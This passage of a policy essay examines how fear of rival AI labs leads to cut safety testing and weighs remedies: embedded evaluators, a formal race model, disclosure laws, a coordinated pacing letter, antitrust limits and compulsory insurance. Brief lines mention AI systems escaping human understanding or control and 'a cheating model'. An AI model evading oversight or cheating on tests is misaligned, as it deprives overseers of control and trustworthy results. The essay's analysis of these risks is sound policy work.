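The choice of members explains much of the result. The organizers deliberately picked people who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did, and a Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. No panel had the job of arguing that the CIA was too alarmed. Somebody leaked the findings to the press as Jimmy Carter prepared to take office, which turned an internal check into a public campaign.

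A lab that wants a useful second opinion should choose reviewers who disagree with one another and ask at least one of them to argue that the rival is further behind than it looks. The reviewers should have nothing to gain from raising alarm, and they should give probabilities and dates so that the lab can score their forecasts along with its own. New evidence is even more useful than a second opinion. For example, satellite photographs in 1961 did more to correct US estimates of Soviet missiles than another panel reading the same reports could have.

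### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside reviewers began moving into the labs in the fall of 2026, though with a different task. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay proposed giving evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Evaluators inside the labs could see a test being shortened as it happened, rather than learning about it later from a leak.

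More than 100 researchers and organization leaders set out conditions for this work in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the lab and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each lab to take in several organizations and let them report where they disagree, which would guard against the one-sidedness of Team B.

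Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR, which will publish its results. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has a large business partnership with Anthropic, so it appears to fail the forum's condition about other business. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

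All six companies in the White House accord have also agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, but they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord, signed on September 29, is voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

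These evaluators examine a lab's own models and safeguards. None of the arrangements assigns anyone to check what the lab's executives believe about their competitors, so a false alarm could still go undetected at a well-audited company.

### Better information about rivals

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice* that accurate information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, even though it may correct false alarms.

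In their model, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

The remaining variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. If enmity is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

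Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. The weaker team can score 1.2 by giving up all safety. The leader must score at least that to win, so it chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4, because the weaker team would have no reason to take reckless risks to win.

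The effect of information appears when the model is averaged over many such races. With two teams, capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster works out as follows:

| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Neither capability | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

Each cut in safety only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if the team doesn't know where it stands, but a team that knows it is just behind can see exactly how much to cut to get ahead.

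In the model, whatever the teams know is true, but fear-driven decisions often rest on false estimates. A leading team that believed its lead was 0.2 when it was really 1.0 would choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of complete safety, creating an unnecessary 80 percent risk of disaster. Correct information would remove that risk.

Later work also weakens the result. In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added chance in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, so that a small lead only improves a team's odds. They found that teams have less reason to cut safety when they learn they are far ahead or far behind, but more when they learn the race is close. Which effect is larger depends on the race.

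Even in the original model, secrecy isn't always safer. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when both teams know everything.

Nobody has tested these models on real labs, and they describe a single race with one winner. Still, they suggest that better information would have helped with the missile gap, where the United States was well ahead, but might do harm between OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be only months apart. In the model, reducing enmity between teams makes races safer regardless of how much the teams know.

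### What the laws require

Laws could limit fear-driven decisions directly by making some safeguards compulsory, whatever a rival does. So far, laws mostly require large developers to disclose their decisions.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | A voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act, which the EU could enforce with fines from August 2026 |
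| Safety framework | Publish it and review it yearly; publish and justify major changes within 30 days | Publish it, on similar lines | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where the risks call for one |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who report risks | No retaliation against safety staff; an anonymous internal channel | No section of its own, though general state labor law applies | A promise not to retaliate; yearly reminders of the reporting policy |

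None of the three bans competitor clauses. Under SB 53, a lab could weaken its safeguards because a rival had done so, as long as it published the change and its reasons. That is close to what OpenAI's clause already requires. New York's legislature first passed a version of its bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have limited competitor clauses, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make such a risk reasonable. The ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

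The EU code comes closest to setting a limit. Companies that sign it must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may not release a model that exceeds that level. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could try to include its rivals' behavior among them, and it would be up to the AI Office to object.

These laws also define incidents by harm or loss of control, so a lab that cut its testing from six weeks to one would normally have nothing to report unless something went wrong. But SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about whether a lab follows its framework, so a lab that secretly skipped a test it had promised to run could be breaking the law. Employees are the people most likely to know about a skipped test, which makes protecting them very important. However, SB 53's ban on retaliation mainly covers people who work on the most serious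 risks, and a product engineer who saw a rushed launch might not qualify.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

If every lab slowed down together, none would have to fear losing its place. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published by employees of the leading labs on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." It warns that companies close to automating AI research might lose the ability to understand or control the results, and says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

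An early version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, soon counted 1,224. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, but almost nobody from Elon Musk's company did. Mowshowitz quotes an early tally, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind.

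The statement is a request to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It doesn't commit the signers or their employers to anything, so a company can easily support it. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

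Some signers had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Joshua Achiam's hope that the new instruments would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, objected that the statement played down the danger of human extinction.

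The labs' leaders went further on September 12, when Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours of its publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That month, the legislators behind the New York, Illinois and California AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". They wrote in a letter that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Third parties would verify the agreement, according to a California State Senate press release.

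*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had already described how such an agreement might work. A lab whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and tell the other labs, which would pause similar work. They would all resume once they had studied the danger and put safeguards in place. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93 percent agreed that a lab should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That question was about a lab's own models, though, and stopping because of a competitor's model is a much bigger sacrifice.

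### The antitrust problem

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If four companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products than competition would have given them. Good motives are a weak defense. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous.

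On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety worries are fake. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", citing executives' statements and press reports. Amodei wrote that some safety discussions would need a legal waiver, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and an OpenAI executive then confirmed weeks of joint work. The plaintiffs present that sequence as evidence of intent. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) mentions possible harm to paying subscribers.

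The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the leaders would use safety to keep others out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust shield at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Two leading labs could profit from an agreement that preserved their lead over smaller ones.

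A full exemption may be unnecessary. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one but wanted guidance, such as a Justice Department letter saying whether the department would challenge a specific plan. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and did not name them in its summary, so this is only a sample of opinion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

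The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation that range from testing one another's models and reporting accidents to a joint pause. A joint pause directly limits output, while sharing a method for catching a cheating model doesn't make anyone's product worse. Felstead argues that even unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation, and that the agencies' general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which might have reassured the labs, lapsed in 2024.

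A law that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't need to make an agreement with each other. It would also cover companies that refused to join a voluntary pact.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would affect how managers weigh the cost of a test against the cost of skipping it. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its own loss from an enormous accident can be far smaller than the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab's own expected loss is only $1 billion. A safety measure that costs $3 billion and halves the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but save the lab only $500 million, so the lab has a financial reason to skip it even without a rival.

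Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring the major AI developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. Ideally, a single specialized insurer, owned jointly by the developers, would cover them all. It could inspect each developer, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover those that ignored its standards. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to care about their safety as well as its own. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through a subsidiary.

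Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurance can make customers more careless, and that insurers have sometimes charged too little to win business or settled for superficial checks. The price of insuring against an unprecedented catastrophe would be largely guesswork.

Another difficulty is that the possible losses may exceed what an insurer can pay. If the insurer in the example could pay at most $200 billion, a fair premium would be about $2 billion, and the safety measure would cut it by $1 billion. Even with the $500 million the lab saves on its own account, the measure would still cost twice what it saves. Compulsory insurance would therefore encourage the cheaper precautions and leave the most expensive ones to regulators. It would also do nothing about a foreign rival that didn't have to buy it.

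### When the threat is real

All of these remedies slow someone down, which is a problem when a rival really is about to win, as sometimes happens. In September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others argued that a slower American industry would let adversaries without the same scruples catch up. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party", because slowing any further would let China's projects pull ahead.

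This is a serious objection, because ignoring a real threat can do as much harm as acting on a false alarm. The CIA's low estimates of the late 1960s were wrong too, and Google was right to see ChatGPT as a strong competitor.

A real threat justifies a shortcut only if the shortcut helps against it, and the NSA's removal of ThinThread's privacy protections had no clear use against al-Qaeda. The decision to skip a test should also depend on how far behind the rival is. A two-week test uses up about 8 percent of a six-month lead, which is a small loss if the test might find a serious fault, but it uses up all of a two-week lead.

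Much of the remaining disagreement is about enmity, the race model's term for how bad a rival's win would be compared with a catastrophe. Someone who believes that Chinese leadership in AI would be almost as bad as a catastrophic accident can rationally accept a large risk of an accident to prevent it, while someone who thinks it would be bad but survivable should accept far less. Safety tests can't settle which view is right, and a lab's chief executive is poorly placed to settle it alone because they also gain from winning.

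Amodei's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and China to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. A speed limit would be more difficult to verify, because satellites could count missile silos, but it is much harder to see what a data center is training.

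Until such an agreement exists, a lab can prepare for a real emergency without giving up its safeguards. It could let the safety office approve a waiver within a day, provided the waiver expires after a month and the lab still runs the skipped test. The expiry date is important because emergency rules tend to linger, as Israel's looser bombing rules did.
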